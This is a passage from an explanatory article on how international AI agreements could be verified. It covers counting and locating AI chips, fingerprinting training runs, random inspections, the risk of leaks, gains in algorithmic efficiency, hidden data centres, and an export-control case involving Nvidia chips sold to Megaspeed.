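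A country can also make up for a shortage of chips by taking longer:

| Chips, each at 40 per cent use | Time needed for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 32,000 | 90 days |
| 8,000 | About a year |
| 1,000 | Almost eight years |

Large sites are fairly easy to find. A hundred thousand chips of this kind need roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a small city, and a lot of cooling. But a thousand need only a megawatt or two and could go unnoticed in an ordinary industrial building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, draws on research into data centre cooling and on methods for checking where individual chips are.

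A server can check a chip's location using the speed of light. It sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled no more than 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow. The check also fails if someone has copied the key from the chip.

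### Finding out what the chips are doing

Counting chips shows the most training that could be done, but not whether anyone trained a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but people understand the dangers too poorly to write such a rule. It proposes instead verifying that chips are not being used for large training runs. Inspectors would first exclude equipment that could not support a large run, such as home computers, and then check the rest.

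The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit has proposed a way to check what developers declare about their training runs. From time to time, each chip would store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short number calculated from the model's weights that changes if the weights change but does not reveal them. The developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer to match each one to a declared run. They could have part of that run repeated to confirm the match.

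Random checks of chips should work well for detecting large training runs. If 32,000 of 100,000 chips had secretly trained a model, inspectors who checked ten at random would have a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one that was used. If the secret run had used only 1,000 chips, they would have about a 10 per cent chance with ten checks, and would need about 300 checks to reach 95 per cent. These figures assume that the owner has not tampered with the chips, which is hard to guarantee when the chips are in the owner's building.

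| What the agreement covers | What a rival could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Size, power supply and cooling | What the computers are doing |
| AI chips | Number, type and location | Chips that nobody declared |
| Large training runs | Fingerprints on a sample of chips | Whether someone has tampered with the chips |
| Small training runs | Very little | Almost everything |
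| Algorithms | Almost nothing | Whether a better method exists |
| Internal deployment | Total computing power | Whether the model is doing research or ordinary work |

Algorithms are hard to verify because an important idea may fit on a few pages or in one person's head. Internal deployment is hard to verify because a company can use the same chips to serve customers or to help design its next model. Domestic evaluators under the SAFE AI Act could interview staff and read internal records to find out how the chips are being used, but a company is unlikely to let a foreign government do the same.

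*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) identifies a deeper problem. Nuclear inspectors use physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI model will do something harmful. Researchers are trying to read models' inner workings, but their methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. A limit on chips avoids this problem because chips can be counted, but AI capabilities could still grow substantially under it, as the number of warheads did under SALT I's limit on missile launchers.

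### Leaks, efficiency and hidden sites

Critics of AI verification have good reason to worry about leaks. Inspectors inside a data centre might steal a model's weights, learn how a company trains its models or discover that the military is using the building. A rival could also use a list of data centres to choose targets. As in nuclear arms control, an effective agreement might require inspections that reveal more than the parties would accept.

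Baker (2023) gives the fullest reply in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He points out that nearly all states have agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Fingerprints and similar methods could protect the data on the chips. By his rough calculations, inspecting large AI data centres would cost about as much as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less.

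Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing secure and affordable ways of checking chips, and on governments setting up a limited system that they could quickly expand. He also considered only large training runs on specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) takes a similar approach, with several overlapping checks so that if one failed, another might still catch cheating. Some rely on security features in the chips or on separate monitoring devices, and others on people, including whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology.

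Better algorithms weaken any limit on computing power. If the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model halved each year, then after three years 3 × 10²⁶ operations would achieve what once took eight times as many. Inspectors could still count every chip correctly, but they could infer much less about a model's capabilities from the fact that it stays within the limit.

Baker suggests updating the limit as training becomes more efficient. But cutting it to an eighth would subject many more companies and universities to it, and a hidden site could matter at an eighth of the size. Domestic law can also fall behind gains in efficiency. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act says the regulator could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but does not mention lowering it.

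The most serious objection is that even a perfect count of declared chips would miss any at undeclared sites. Early nuclear inspections similarly concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, so governments greatly strengthened the system. Inspectors now also investigate suspicious sites, often after tips from national intelligence agencies. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, which is encouraging, though some failures may not have been discovered.

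Inspectors searching for hidden AI sites would have some advantages. Only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The millions of chips that companies have already sold would be harder to trace. Those chips will gradually become obsolete, but more slowly if training becomes more efficient.

### Chip counting in practice

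No AI agreement yet includes inspections of this kind. The nearest practical experience comes from American export controls, a one-sided form of chip accounting that restricts sales of advanced chips to China. A recent case shows how this accounting can fail. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold chips to a company called Megaspeed, which lawmakers say diverted some to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told members of Congress in December 2026 that he had been unaware of this. Earlier that year he had told Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether he had really counted them.

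Whatever the investigations find, the US government was relying largely on a seller's word about its own customer. A treaty would need a count of chips that neither the seller nor the buyer controlled, repeated often enough to detect when chips moved. Electronic location checks could help if manufacturers built them into new chips.

Drawing on history, Baker advises beginning with something modest. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones, and the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and favour starting with confidence-building measures, in which governments share information about military AI without agreeing to limits. They also warn that AI may change during the years it takes to negotiate a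 treaty. Nuclear inspectors had decades to improve their methods, partly because the missiles they were counting changed slowly.
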